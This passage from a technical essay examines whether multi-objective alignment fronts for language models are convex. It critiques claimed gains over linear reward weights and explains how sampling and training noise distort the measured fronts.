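| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Humor | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Harmlessness | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Humor | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Humor | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Harmlessness | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Humor | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
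| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Humor | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | Humor | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Helpfulness | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Helpfulness | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

We should expect this from a nearly flat front. On an exactly flat one, every point between the specialized models is equivalent to some mixture of them, so its weighted score is an average of theirs and can't exceed the best of the three. At equal weights, the specialized models score 0.11, 0.47 and 0.66, which average 0.41, and the two blends score close to that. The prediction blend would have to be 0.22 higher on every reward to match the humor model, but no blend is more than 0.047 above the plane.

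The three specialized models tie on weighted score when the weights are 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, and a blend can score highest only near those weights. At exactly those weights, the best of the 23 models is the interpolated model for weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. None of the ten settings is close enough to the tie for either of its own blends to score highest.

The blends may still have succeeded at their task, because the table leaves out the KL penalty. Subtracting it would help a blend that stayed closer to the reference model than the specialized models did, and the difference in KL distance wouldn't have to be large. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) tuned models on the same three rewards with a starting β of 0.2. With that β and rewards on the table's scale, the humor model's lead of 0.22 at equal weights would disappear if its KL distance were 1.1 larger than the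 blend's.

Without the KL distances, we also can't tell whether the front at a fixed KL distance is flat or bulges outward. In the Gaussian case, a chart of rewards alone should be flat when all the models have the same β, even if the front at a fixed KL distance bulges outward. The 20 blends fit that prediction, but they would also fit a front that is flat at every KL distance.

### What one user loses

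Suppose a user wants the lowest of the three average scores to be as high as possible, and values a point of humor the same as a point of helpfulness. The best published model for this user is the blend that failed the plane test. It scores (0.23, 0.48, 0.32), so its lowest score is 0.23. The equal-weight interpolated model is almost as good, with a lowest score of 0.22, and none of the specialized models has a lowest score above −0.11.

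A random mixture of the three models does about 0.12 better for this user than a single published blend. If all three averages are equal, their weighted score equals that same value, so the balanced point on the plane is (0.355, 0.355, 0.355). Sending 39.2% of prompts to the helpfulness model, 45.5% to the harmlessness model and 15.3% to the humor model gives about that score on each reward.

Mixing two blends is better still. If 52% of prompts go to the interpolated model for weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and 48% go to the prediction blend for weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the average scores are about (0.38, 0.40, 0.38), so the user's loss from choosing a single published model rises to about 0.15.

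Most of this loss probably comes from the coarse grid of weights, which has only ten settings for three rewards. None of the published blends is balanced. The interpolated models score (0.09, 0.58, 0.66) at weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.49, 0.22, 0.46) at equal weights. An interpolated model halfway between these two might score about (0.29, 0.40, 0.56), which would reduce the loss. If blends between the grid points lie as close to the plane as those on the grid, a finer search should find a single blend that scores about 0.35 on each reward.

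Individual responses from the mixture can still do well on one reward and badly on another. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a hit man in Florida. The harmlessness model's response was "I'm sorry, I don't," and the humor model's was "I know a guy." A mixture that randomly sends 15% of prompts to the humor model would sometimes return the second response. The response from an equal blend of the two models' predictions was an apology and a statement that it didn't know anyone in Florida. That blend could be the better choice for a user who needs every response to be safe, even if a mixture has higher average scores.

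### The same test on two rewards

Kong and colleagues repeated both kinds of blending on Llama 2 7B, with the same reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. They don't print the individual rewards, but we can recover some of them from two numbers they report for each setting. One is the weighted sum of the rewards, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the other is the largest weighted shortfall of any reward from 1. When only two weights are non-zero, the two weighted shortfalls add up to 1 minus the weighted sum.

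For example, the prediction blend with weights of 0.6 for harmlessness and 0.4 for helpfulness has a weighted sum of 0.522 and a largest weighted shortfall of 0.295. The two weighted shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.478, so the other is 0.183. Dividing each by its weight and subtracting the result from 1 gives scores of 0.51 for harmlessness and 0.54 for helpfulness. This assumes that the larger shortfall belongs to harmlessness, since the opposite assignment would make the scores jump back and forth as the weights change.

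| Weight on harmlessness | Prediction blending (harmlessness, helpfulness) | Retrained for each weight (harmlessness, helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.21, 0.86) | (0.14, 0.98) |
| 0.4 | (0.34, 0.72) | (0.24, 0.91) |
| 0.6 | (0.51, 0.54) | (0.42, 0.76) |
| 0.8 | (0.66, 0.39) | (0.67, 0.58) |

The points in each column lie almost on a straight line. The two middle blends are 0.002 and 0.004 below the line between the outer blends, meaning that adding that amount to both rewards would put them on the line. Of the two middle retrained models, one is 0.001 above the line between the outer retrained models and the other is 0.005 below it. The retrained models are clearly further out, so blending loses some reward, but the two methods give fronts of nearly the same shape.

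Results on BeaverTails prompts, with different reward models for helpfulness and safety, are less uniform. The prediction blends for helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 score about 0.06 on helpfulness and 0.96 on safety. At weights of 0.7 and above, they score at least 0.96 on helpfulness and less than 0.04 on safety. Nearly all the change happens between weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The equal-weight blend averages 0.463 over the two rewards, while a coin toss between the blends for 0.1 and 0.9 averages 0.507, so the equal-weight blend fails the chord test by about 0.045. This shortfall is larger than any in the three-reward table.

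The front itself has no dent there. A model that Kong and colleagues trained directly on equal weights averages 0.592, far above the coin toss. Their own method combines the same specialized models but chooses the proportions separately for each layer and context, and it averages 0.613. Ordinary interpolation averages 0.517, while a coin toss between its own models near the ends averages 0.514. A researcher using the same prompts and rewards could therefore measure a dent, a straight line or a large bulge, depending on how the middle model was made.

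The distance penalty used in training can also change the result. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues used DPO to tune three versions of Mistral 7B, one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They stopped training early and scored the models on 200 prompts. With the usual KL penalty, an equal blend of the models' predictions beat all three specialized models on all three rewards, while the interpolated model scored below the helpfulness model on all three. When the researchers replaced the KL divergence with the 0.3- or 0.5-divergence, a single specialized model beat the prediction blend on all three rewards.

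Interpolated curves may have dents because averaging parameters only approximates blending predictions. Erdogan (2026) tested this explanation in a smaller experiment in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on helpfulness and verbosity. One version used ordinary DPO. The other replaced the network with a linear approximation around its starting parameters, so that averaging the parameters also averages the token scores.

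Erdogan measured each model's accuracy as the share of labeled pairs in which it gave the preferred response a higher average log-probability. At equal helpfulness accuracy, the ordinary interpolated models had verbosity accuracy as much as 0.028 below the straight line between their endpoints. The linear version was as much as 0.022 above its own line. This fits the explanation, though the two versions also used different learning rates. Even the ordinary model specialized in verbosity ranked only 39% of the verbosity pairs correctly, so these accuracies are weak evidence about a real trade-off. Erdogan's reward-model scores are no better for a chord test, because the same helpfulness model scores 31.50 in one set of results and 50.54 in another.

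## Methods that claim to beat fixed linear weights

Several recent papers motivate a new training method by noting that fixed linear weights miss the non-convex parts of a front, then report that the method beats models trained with such weights. But non-convexity can't explain a win on every reward. If a model has maximized its weighted sum of rewards minus the KL penalty, no other model at the same KL distance can beat it on every reward, because the other model would then have a higher weighted sum. This holds even if the other model is in a non-convex part of the front. So when a new method beats a linear baseline on every reward, either the baseline's training didn't fully maximize its objective or the new model moved further from the reference model.

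By contrast, a model inside a dent in the front would score higher than each neighboring linear-weight model on one reward and lower on another, and it would lie below the line between those neighbors.

### Wins on every reward

Lu and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the Math500 set of math problems. They used three rewards, each either 0 or 1. Accuracy requires the right final answer, and clarity requires explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". Conciseness compares a response's length with the average length of earlier responses, so the target gets harder to meet as responses get shorter.

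Their baselines use three fixed sets of weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity: (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), called accuracy-focused; equal weights, called balanced; and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), called efficiency-focused. The first new method keeps the same weights but multiplies the total reward by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint, a snapshot of the model during training, adds to the front of earlier checkpoints. The multiplier is 0.5 if the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 if it adds a lot. Since the weights on the three rewards never change, the method has no way to aim for an unsupported point. The multiplier can only change the size of the updates and the strength of the rewards relative to the KL penalty.

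The table gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity for three reinforcement learning algorithms. Each value is an average over the non-dominated checkpoints from training.

| Algorithm | Weights | Fixed weights alone | With the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Accuracy-focused | 0.832, 701, 0.962 | 0.850, 619, 0.970 |
| GRPO | Balanced | 0.832, 687, 0.935 | 0.825, 683, 0.955 |
| GRPO | Efficiency-focused | 0.837, 650, 0.970 | 0.840, 731, 0.967 |
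| REINFORCE | Accuracy-focused | 0.789, 837, 0.977 | 0.805, 827, 0.988 |
| REINFORCE | Balanced | 0.798, 872, 0.994 | 0.788, 837, 0.978 |
| REINFORCE | Efficiency-focused | 0.778, 676, 0.985 | 0.790, 618, 1.000 |
| RLOO | Accuracy-focused | 0.827, 677, 0.965 | 0.829, 813, 0.940 |
| RLOO | Balanced | 0.820, 720, 0.940 | 0.823, 639, 0.955 |
| RLOO | Efficiency-focused | 0.830, 565, 0.967 | 0.843, 700, 0.980 |

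The multiplier improved all three measures in four of the nine comparisons and gave mixed results in the other five. With GRPO and accuracy-focused weights, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and responses shortened from 701 to 619 tokens. With GRPO and balanced weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825.

In the standard form of GRPO, the multiplier should make almost no difference. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every reward in the group also doubles the standard deviation, so the training signal stays the same. If Lu and colleagues kept that division, the GRPO rows mostly compare two runs of the same method.

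The averages also can't reveal a dent in the front, because an average over several checkpoints is what a random mixture of them would score and doesn't show where any single checkpoint lies. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that better averages don't guarantee a better front, and they also plot the checkpoints separately. In those plots, they point to REINFORCE fronts that dominate the baselines, a dominance that a dent can't explain.

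Their second method does change the weights. It starts with equal weights and gives more to an objective if its gradient (the direction in parameter space that improves it fastest) is large and points in a similar direction to the gradients of the others. The weights are derived as those that should most improve the *unweighted sum* of the objectives at the next step. The method therefore still optimizes a fixed linear objective with equal weights, and it changes the weights during training to improve that objective faster.

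In its own experiment, this method beat all three baselines on every measure with REINFORCE. With GRPO, it matched the accuracy of the most accurate baseline, and its responses were clearer and about 180 tokens shorter than those of any baseline. With RLOO, it produced the shortest and clearest responses, but the efficiency-focused baseline was more accurate. These baselines were mostly worse than those in the first experiment, although both experiments used the same model, data and weights. The second experiment used a different learning-rate schedule, left the per-token KL penalty out of the rewards and effectively turned off clipping, which normally limits the size of each update.

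| Algorithm | Efficiency-focused weights, second experiment | Efficiency-focused weights, first experiment | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.835, 842, 0.950 | 0.837, 650, 0.970 | 0.836, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 0.755, 1361, 0.825 | 0.778, 676, 0.985 | 0.802, 1202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 0.830, 824, 0.940 | 0.830, 565, 0.967 | 0.820, 701, 0.980 |

The fixed weights from the first experiment nearly match the new method with GRPO and beat it with RLOO, giving higher accuracy and shorter responses. The training settings therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether the weights change.

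Accuracy, brevity and clarity also conflicted little on Qwen3-8B. Models trained only for accuracy stayed close in KL divergence to models trained only for clarity throughout training. Shorter responses did reduce accuracy on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Lu and colleagues' methods gave only "limited gains" there. An advantage over linear weights should have appeared on these two models, because a front can have a dent only if the rewards conflict.

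*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) also reports wins on every reward. Its method, PAMA, chooses new weights at each update. It estimates an advantage for each reward, which is how much better an action turned out than expected, and sets negative advantages to zero. It then picks the weights that make the weighted advantage as small as possible. The smallest advantage therefore determines the update, and an action that does no better than expected on even one reward gets no reinforcement.

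PAMA provably converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective. Exact training with linear weights also ends at such a point, so the proof doesn't show that PAMA can reach non-convex parts of the front that linear weights miss.

PAMA's baselines include one fixed weighted sum of the rewards. When used to train GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write long, positive movie reviews, PAMA scored 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length. The fixed weights scored lower on both, at 1.62 and 1.23, so training had probably not maximized their weighted sum.

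On Llama 2 7B, where the rewards were harmlessness and length, the result was mixed.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| MGDA-UB, an earlier gradient-balancing method | −0.28 | 9.08 |

The fixed-weight model's point is below the line between the MGDA-UB and PAMA points. Sending 79% of prompts to the MGDA-UB model and 21% to PAMA's would match the fixed-weight model's harmlessness and raise the length reward to 7.83. PAMA's point is at one end of the line, and its model has the highest weighted sum of the three when harmlessness has a weight above about 0.89. It is therefore not in a dent among these three points, since a point in a dent would be below the line between the other two.

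The ranking of PAMA and fixed weights also depends on who ran the experiment. Lu and colleagues wrote their own version of PAMA because its code wasn't public. Trained with GRPO on Math500, their version averaged 0.36 accuracy and used 1,936 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048, while fixed weights reached at least 0.83 accuracy with about 700 tokens or fewer.

### Narrow coverage and collapsed text

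In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) blame linear weights for two other problems: models that cover only a narrow part of the front, and text that becomes repetitive or shrinks to a few words. Their method represents a preference as a direction in the chart of rewards. It scores a dataset of 160,000 examples, keeps those on or near the front of the data, and fine-tunes Llama 2 7B on the 100 examples closest to the chosen direction. A second round of fine-tuning uses 50 examples written by the models from the first round.

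They count a response as collapsed if it has fewer than five words or repeats a short phrase more than three times. The table shows their results for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | Collapsed responses | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on weighted rewards | 35.4% | 0.378 |
| Parameter interpolation | 31.3% | 0.361 |
| Prediction blending | 49.7% | 0.355 |
| MODPO | 14.0% | 0.507 |
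| Rewards-in-Context | 41.9% | 0.633 |
| ParetoHqD | 7.0% | 0.753 |

Methods with linear weights don't consistently collapse more than methods without them. MODPO trains on a weighted sum and collapses least among the five baselines, while Rewards-in-Context puts the requested scores in the prompt instead and collapses in 42% of responses.

Gu and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. Fine-tuning on the full dataset led to collapse in 35.7% of responses. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the highest weighted sum cut this to 6.7%, and choosing 100 examples by direction cut it to 6.1%, so almost all of the improvement came from using fewer, better examples. Linear weights can't have caused the 35.7% collapse rate, because ranking examples by a weighted sum makes no difference if the model trains on all of them.

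The evidence on coverage has a similar problem. Gu and colleagues describe the front of their original data as convex, yet linear selection produced a narrower range of models on that data too. Different weights often selected the same examples, so the models were similar. To show the effect of a dent, the researchers built a subset of the data with a dent in its front, and linear selection took no examples from inside the dent.

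This correctly shows how a weighted sum selects examples, but each point in that chart is a single response, while a trade-off front plots a model's averages over many responses. A model that mixes responses from both sides of a dent in the data can have average rewards above the dent, as the coin toss did in the three-response example.

### Irregular results from linear weights

Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, study a two-level problem in which the outer level decides how much each training dataset counts and the inner level trains a model on the resulting mixture. They tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and measured its losses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their method minimizes the largest weighted loss (weighted Chebyshev, also spelled Tchebycheff), and they compare it with two older algorithms that minimize a weighted sum of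 the losses.

Zhang and colleagues gave one criterion a weight of 0.96 and the others 0.01 each. With the older algorithms, the favored criterion didn't always come out relatively best. They attribute this to the "highly nonconvex nature" of language model training. But as the theory section showed, rewards can be non-convex in the parameters even when the front has no dent.

The irregularity can't come from a dent in any case. Write *f<sub>k</sub>* for the loss on criterion *k*, and suppose model A exactly minimizes the weighted sum that favors the first criterion. For any other model B,

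$$f_1(A) - f_1(B) \;\le\; \frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=2}^{5}\big(f_k(B) - f_k(A)\big)$$

Model B can therefore beat A on the favored criterion by at most about 1% of what it loses in total on the other four. This limit holds whatever the shape of the front, so a clearly better B would mean that A's training didn't find the minimum. Results at such extreme weights also can't show whether the front has a dent, because a dent would be in the middle.

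The comparison changes both the training algorithm and the way of combining losses. Zhang and colleagues explain that adapting the older algorithms to the Chebyshev objective would be nontrivial.

Their charts plot one divided by the loss, which can create a dent that is absent from the losses. Suppose three models have losses of (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), which lie on a straight line. Their reciprocals are about (1, 0.33), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.33, 1). The middle model is now far below the midpoint of the other two, which is about (0.67, 0.67).

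### Other ways to win

Faster training is another possible explanation for the gains. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, a model trained only for conciseness reached its shortest responses at about step 165, while a model trained only for clarity kept improving until after step 240. Shifting weight from a reward that has stopped improving to one that hasn't will help if training ends early. The method that changes its weights reached its front 6.1 steps sooner on average than fixed weights, which took about 70 steps, but the reward multiplier saved no steps on average.

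Another is scale, because a reward with a larger range contributes more to a weighted sum and its gradient. In the Llama 2 experiment of He and Maghsudi, the length reward could reach 29, while the three models' average harmlessness scores differed by less than 1. Unless the fixed weights corrected for this, the weighted sum mostly rewarded length. The length reward could also reach 29 in their experiment with a larger GPT-2, where the fixed-weight model learned to write longer responses but barely became funnier. Rescaling the rewards, which amounts to choosing different linear weights, might have been enough to fix this.

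A method can also gain on every reward by moving further from the reference model. In the Gaussian example, halving β doubled the gain in average reward but quadrupled the KL distance.

The baselines often get less search effort too. Lu and colleagues tried only three sets of weights, with the weight on accuracy always between 0.25 and 0.5. Gu and colleagues used 11 preferences for their own method but five for reinforcement learning and MODPO, to limit compute. He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with one weighted sum. The number of checkpoints also matters. When a front is built from the best checkpoints in a run, adding more can expand the front but can't shrink it.

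Researchers who train one network for several tasks met this problem earlier. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reports a large comparison in which specialized optimizers reached no solutions that weighted sums couldn't. It warns that under-tuned baselines can create the illusion of large gains. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several studies in which weighted sums matched or beat specialized optimizers, and identifies the effort of finding good weights as the main remaining difficulty.

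### Comparisons that change little besides the objective

Of the language model experiments discussed so far, the Panacea comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective, and in it linear weights did slightly better than Tchebycheff training. Work on other kinds of models gives a better idea of what to expect when a front isn't convex.

*Enhancing Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning Through Kernel Diversity* (2026) replaces a linear objective with a Chebyshev one and keeps every other component fixed. It attributes its method's gains mainly to the other components, except on DTLZ2, a standard test problem with a front that linear weights can't cover. On DTLZ2, the method with the Chebyshev objective beat all but one of its competitors. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, similarly found that a smoothed Chebyshev objective gave the most robust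 hypervolume on highly non-convex fronts.

Elsewhere, the way objectives are combined often makes little difference. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026), on generative models for optimization, tried four ways of combining objectives and got the same front quality from each. In an image-classification test in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), the smoothed objective reached 90.98% average accuracy and an equally weighted sum reached 90.90%. That test compares the two at a single compromise, so it doesn't measure how well either covers a front.

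*Harmony Harness* (2026) applies a Tchebycheff objective to the software that surrounds a language model agent. On one coding benchmark, the front contained only two versions of that software in early rounds, and in the last round a single version was best on both objectives. Any positive linear weights would have picked that version too. *Harmony Harness* acknowledges that the guarantee for non-convex fronts matters only when objectives conflict. It instead credits the Tchebycheff objective with making the search reject changes that improve one objective by sacrificing the other.

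### A decisive test

A decisive test needs a strong set of linear baselines. A researcher would put the rewards on a common scale, train models at many weights, add weights wherever neighboring models are far apart, and repeat the runs with different random seeds. Each linear model should also pass the earlier check on net rewards, which requires that no other model, including those from the new method, has a higher weighted sum under that linear model's weights.

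The new method should use the same starting model, data and compute as fixed linear weights, and differ only in how it combines the rewards. The researcher would then adjust β so that all the models have the same KL distance.

Suppose two neighboring linear models score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), no weights produce a model between them, and the new method repeatedly scores (0.6, 0.6). No random mixture of the two linear models matches that score. But with equal weights, the new method's weighted sum is 0.6 and each neighbor's is 0.55, so linear training with those weights should have found this point or a better one. The result would show that linear training failed, which could matter a great deal in practice, but it wouldn't show that the front has a dent.

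If the new method repeatedly scores (0.5, 0.5), that indicates a dent in the front formed by single models. Neither neighbor beats it on both rewards, but for any weights, one of them has a higher weighted sum. Choosing between the neighbors by coin toss still averages (0.55, 0.55) without exceeding their KL distance, so a user who cares only about averages loses nothing without the new method.

The last step is therefore to show that the new model offers something no random mixture of the linear models can match. For example, the researcher could count the responses that score at least 0.4 on both rewards. If 90% of the new model's responses meet this bar and at most 20% of either neighboring linear model's do, no mixture of those neighbors can exceed 20%. A developer who cares about this share could also train on it directly as a reward. None of the four papers that blame linear weights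 reports such a result.

### Why the practical front might still sag

The best argument for these methods is that developers train limited models for a limited time. A small update to a model may not be able to match the results of choosing at random between two models, and a developer may not want to run both or give users inconsistent answers. The front of single models that training reaches could then curve inward, even though the ideal front can't. Developers often want balanced compromises, and linear weights might then miss them, as they did in the small linear networks of *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*.

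Training can make a small sag in the front worse. With a weighted sum, a model can make up for a drop in one reward by improving the other, so a run with equal weights may drift toward one end of the front. With a Tchebycheff objective, improving the other reward doesn't make up for the drop. Something like this drift happened to the assistant model of Gupta and colleagues, which collapsed into two modes until they changed the mix of training weights.

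A new method can also be worth using when the front is convex, because it may take less compute. ParetoHqD took 56 GPU hours for 11 preferences, while reinforcement learning on weighted rewards took 2,273 for five. If one run with changing weights finds a good compromise, it also saves the compute needed to search for fixed weights.

The two models on which Lu and colleagues saw limited gains would be good candidates for the decisive test, because accuracy and brevity conflict in both. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models' limited capacity may partly explain this conflict.

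## How sampling and training noise change the apparent shape

Every point on a published front is an estimate, because researchers score a model's responses to a sample of prompts, and other prompts would have given slightly different averages. Many of the dents and bulges described so far measure only a few hundredths, and errors of that size are common.

### The standard error of a chord test

Suppose a researcher scores two end models and a middle model on *n* prompts each, with average scores *a*, *b* and *m*. The middle model's height above the halfway point of the chord is

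$$h = m - \frac{a+b}{2}$$

If every model gets its own random prompts and scores vary between prompts with standard deviation σ, each average has a variance of σ²/*n*. The ends count by half, so each adds only a quarter of that variance to *h*:

$$\mathrm{SE}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac14\Big)} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1.5}{n}}$$

For a point closer to one end, the 1.5 rises toward 2, because the comparison then depends mostly on that end's average. With two rewards, σ is the spread of their weighted sum, with weights chosen so that both ends score the same. Conflicting rewards partly cancel in this sum, which makes σ smaller. For example, if each reward has a spread of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, the sum with weights of 0.5 each has a spread of 0.5.

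With σ = 1, the standard error of the gap is 0.15 at 64 prompts, 0.087 at 200 and 0.027 at 2,000. For a gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, each model needs about 15,000 prompts. Even then, the researcher would miss a true gap of 0.02 half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to be smaller than the true one as larger. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 30,000 prompts per model.

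### Scoring every model on the same prompts

Sharing prompts between models reduces the error at no cost. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models by their score difference on each question, because models tend to find the same questions hard. The chord test works the same way with three models. The researcher computes *m* − (*a* + *b*)/2 for each prompt and divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. Anything about a prompt that raises all three scores equally drops out. If the scores of any two models have correlation ρ across prompts, the standard error becomes

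$$\mathrm{SE}(h) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1.5\,(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

| Prompts | Separate prompts | Shared prompts, ρ = 0.5 | Shared prompts, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.153 | 0.108 | 0.068 |
| 200 | 0.087 | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| 640 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Needed for a gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors | 15,000 | 7,500 | 3,000 |

The correlation between models specialized in conflicting rewards may be low. For example, when a prompt asks for help with a crime, one model's response will probably score high on helpfulness and the other's low.

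Prompts can also be related to each other, which makes the real error larger than these formulas give. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The true errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

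### Prompts, responses and training runs

Scores vary for several reasons, and adding prompts doesn't reduce all of the variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers to a fixed question. When two models answer the same questions, the answer noise is usually larger, so averaging several answers per question helps a lot. On HumanEval, a test with 164 coding problems, comparing two models on the same questions and averaging over several answers reduces the smallest detectable difference between them from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

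Suppose that in a chord test σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 40% of each model's variance comes from randomness in its responses. The variance of *h* is then 0.75/*n*, including 0.60/*n* from response noise. Sampling four responses per prompt reduces the response noise to 0.15/*n*, so the researcher needs 3,000 prompts instead of 7,500 for a gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors. This takes 12,000 responses per model instead of 7,500, so it makes sense mainly when good prompts are scarce.

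Greedy decoding removes response noise but may not reduce the total noise. Miller gives an example of true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Always taking the more likely answer turns these probabilities into zeros and ones, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Sampling more answers to each question can't reduce this variance. The greedy model is also a different policy, with its own position on the chart.

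Training adds a third kind of noise. Two runs with the same weights and data but different random seeds produce different models. If their true average scores vary with standard deviation τ, training adds 1.5τ² to the variance of *h*, however many prompts the researcher uses. With τ = 0.02 and one run per model, the standard error can't fall below 0.024. The researcher would need at least six training runs for each of the three models before a gap of 0.02 equaled two standard errors.

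Training noise matters for judging whether blending models generally produces a sag, but not for judging whether a particular blend lies below the line between its own specialized models, since that doesn't depend on what other training runs would have produced.

Very little published evidence shows how much language model fronts vary between training runs. The main example is the three-seed experiment by Zhong and colleagues, who judged all three fronts convex by eye. Shi and colleagues averaged three seeds for their MODPO baseline but not for their own method.

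Jiang and colleagues ran their language model training only once, but they ran a much smaller experiment eight times. In it, an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. With evenly spaced weights, the hypervolume was 890 ± 270, and the longest gap on the front was 75 ± 97 times the shortest. The weights were the same each time, so a single run could have produced a fairly even front or one with a very large gap. Language model training starts from a capable reference model, which may make the results more consistent, but nobody seems to have measured this for whole fronts.

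Prompt noise still needs to be calculated when training is repeated. As Wang points out, if every run is scored on the same questions, the variation between runs doesn't measure how the results would change with other questions.

### Are the published gaps larger than the noise?

A chord test on one of the 64-prompt batches that Jiang and colleagues used for summaries would have a standard error of about 0.15σ, and pooling all ten batches would reduce it to 0.05σ. Their hypervolume comparison is also less certain than it looks. Dividing the standard deviations across batches by √10 gives standard errors of about 0.11 for the adapted weights and 0.10 for the evenly spaced ones. If the batches were independent, the adapted weights' lead of 0.27 is about 1.8 combined standard errors. Comparing the two sets of weights batch by batch on shared prompts could be more conclusive.

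Shi and colleagues used 2,000 prompts for the three-reward table of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, where the blends lay between 0.012 below and 0.047 above the plane through the specialized models. They don't report how much scores vary across prompts, so judging whether these distances exceed sampling noise requires assumptions. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the rewards are uncorrelated and each model is scored on different prompts, the weighted sum that defines the plane has a standard deviation of 0.63, and the blends' distances from the plane have standard errors of 0.016 to 0.019.

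Under these assumptions, the one blend below the plane is less than one standard error below it, which is no evidence of a dent. The six highest blends are 2.0 to 2.7 standard errors above the plane, but they aren't six independent pieces of evidence, because all of them are compared with the same three specialized models. If the helpfulness model scored too low because of the prompts sampled for it, every blend near it would look too high.

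The average height of the 20 blends above the plane is about 0.02. Its standard error, allowing for the shared specialized models, is about 0.009, so the blends probably do lie slightly above the plane on average. But if the rewards' standard deviations were more than about 1.3, even the highest blend would be less than two standard errors above the plane. Shared prompts would reduce the standard errors, but calculating by how much requires the score for each prompt.

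The largest hull gap discussed earlier, 0.038, is about 2.1 standard errors by the same calculation. That would be weak evidence of a dent if the researcher had chosen the blend and the mixture in advance. But the mixture was the best that could be made from 22 other models, and the blend it beat was the only one of 20 below the plane. Selecting them this way produces apparent gaps even when the true front has no dent.

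The smaller experiments by Shi and colleagues, on safety and on helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, used only 200 prompts, so gaps of a few hundredths in their results are well within the noise unless scores vary very little between prompts.

### How a straight front appears to have dents

If a front is perfectly straight and the models' errors are independent with equal variance, a single middle model will fall below the chord between the two end models half the time. With two evenly spaced models between the ends, the chance that at least one falls below is 70%. With nine, as in an experiment with weights in steps of 0.1, it is about 96%, so almost every such chart will appear to have a dent.

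The dents can also be fairly deep. If each model gets 2,000 separate prompts and the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of nine points will on average be at least 0.033 below the chord. The hull gap is even more sensitive to noise because it compares a point with every mixture of the others, including models that scored high by chance because of the prompts they got.

Noise is much less likely to create false dents between the ends of a convex front that bulges clearly. It is mainly a problem on nearly flat fronts, which are common on charts of rewards alone, as explained in the theory section.

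### How selection pushes a front outward

Researchers often plot only the models that no other measured model dominates. Suppose neighboring models on a straight front differ by 0.02 on each reward. A model that scores 0.03 too low on both rewards is dropped because its neighbors dominate it. One that scores 0.03 too high on both is kept, and its two nearest neighbors are dropped. The plotted points therefore lie too far out on average. A model in the middle of the front whose training really failed can also be dropped, and the gap it leaves looks like the result of a coarse grid.

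*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) re-evaluated a solution from the apparent front in simulations of laser control. The results formed a cloud of points, and the original point was one of the luckiest outliers.

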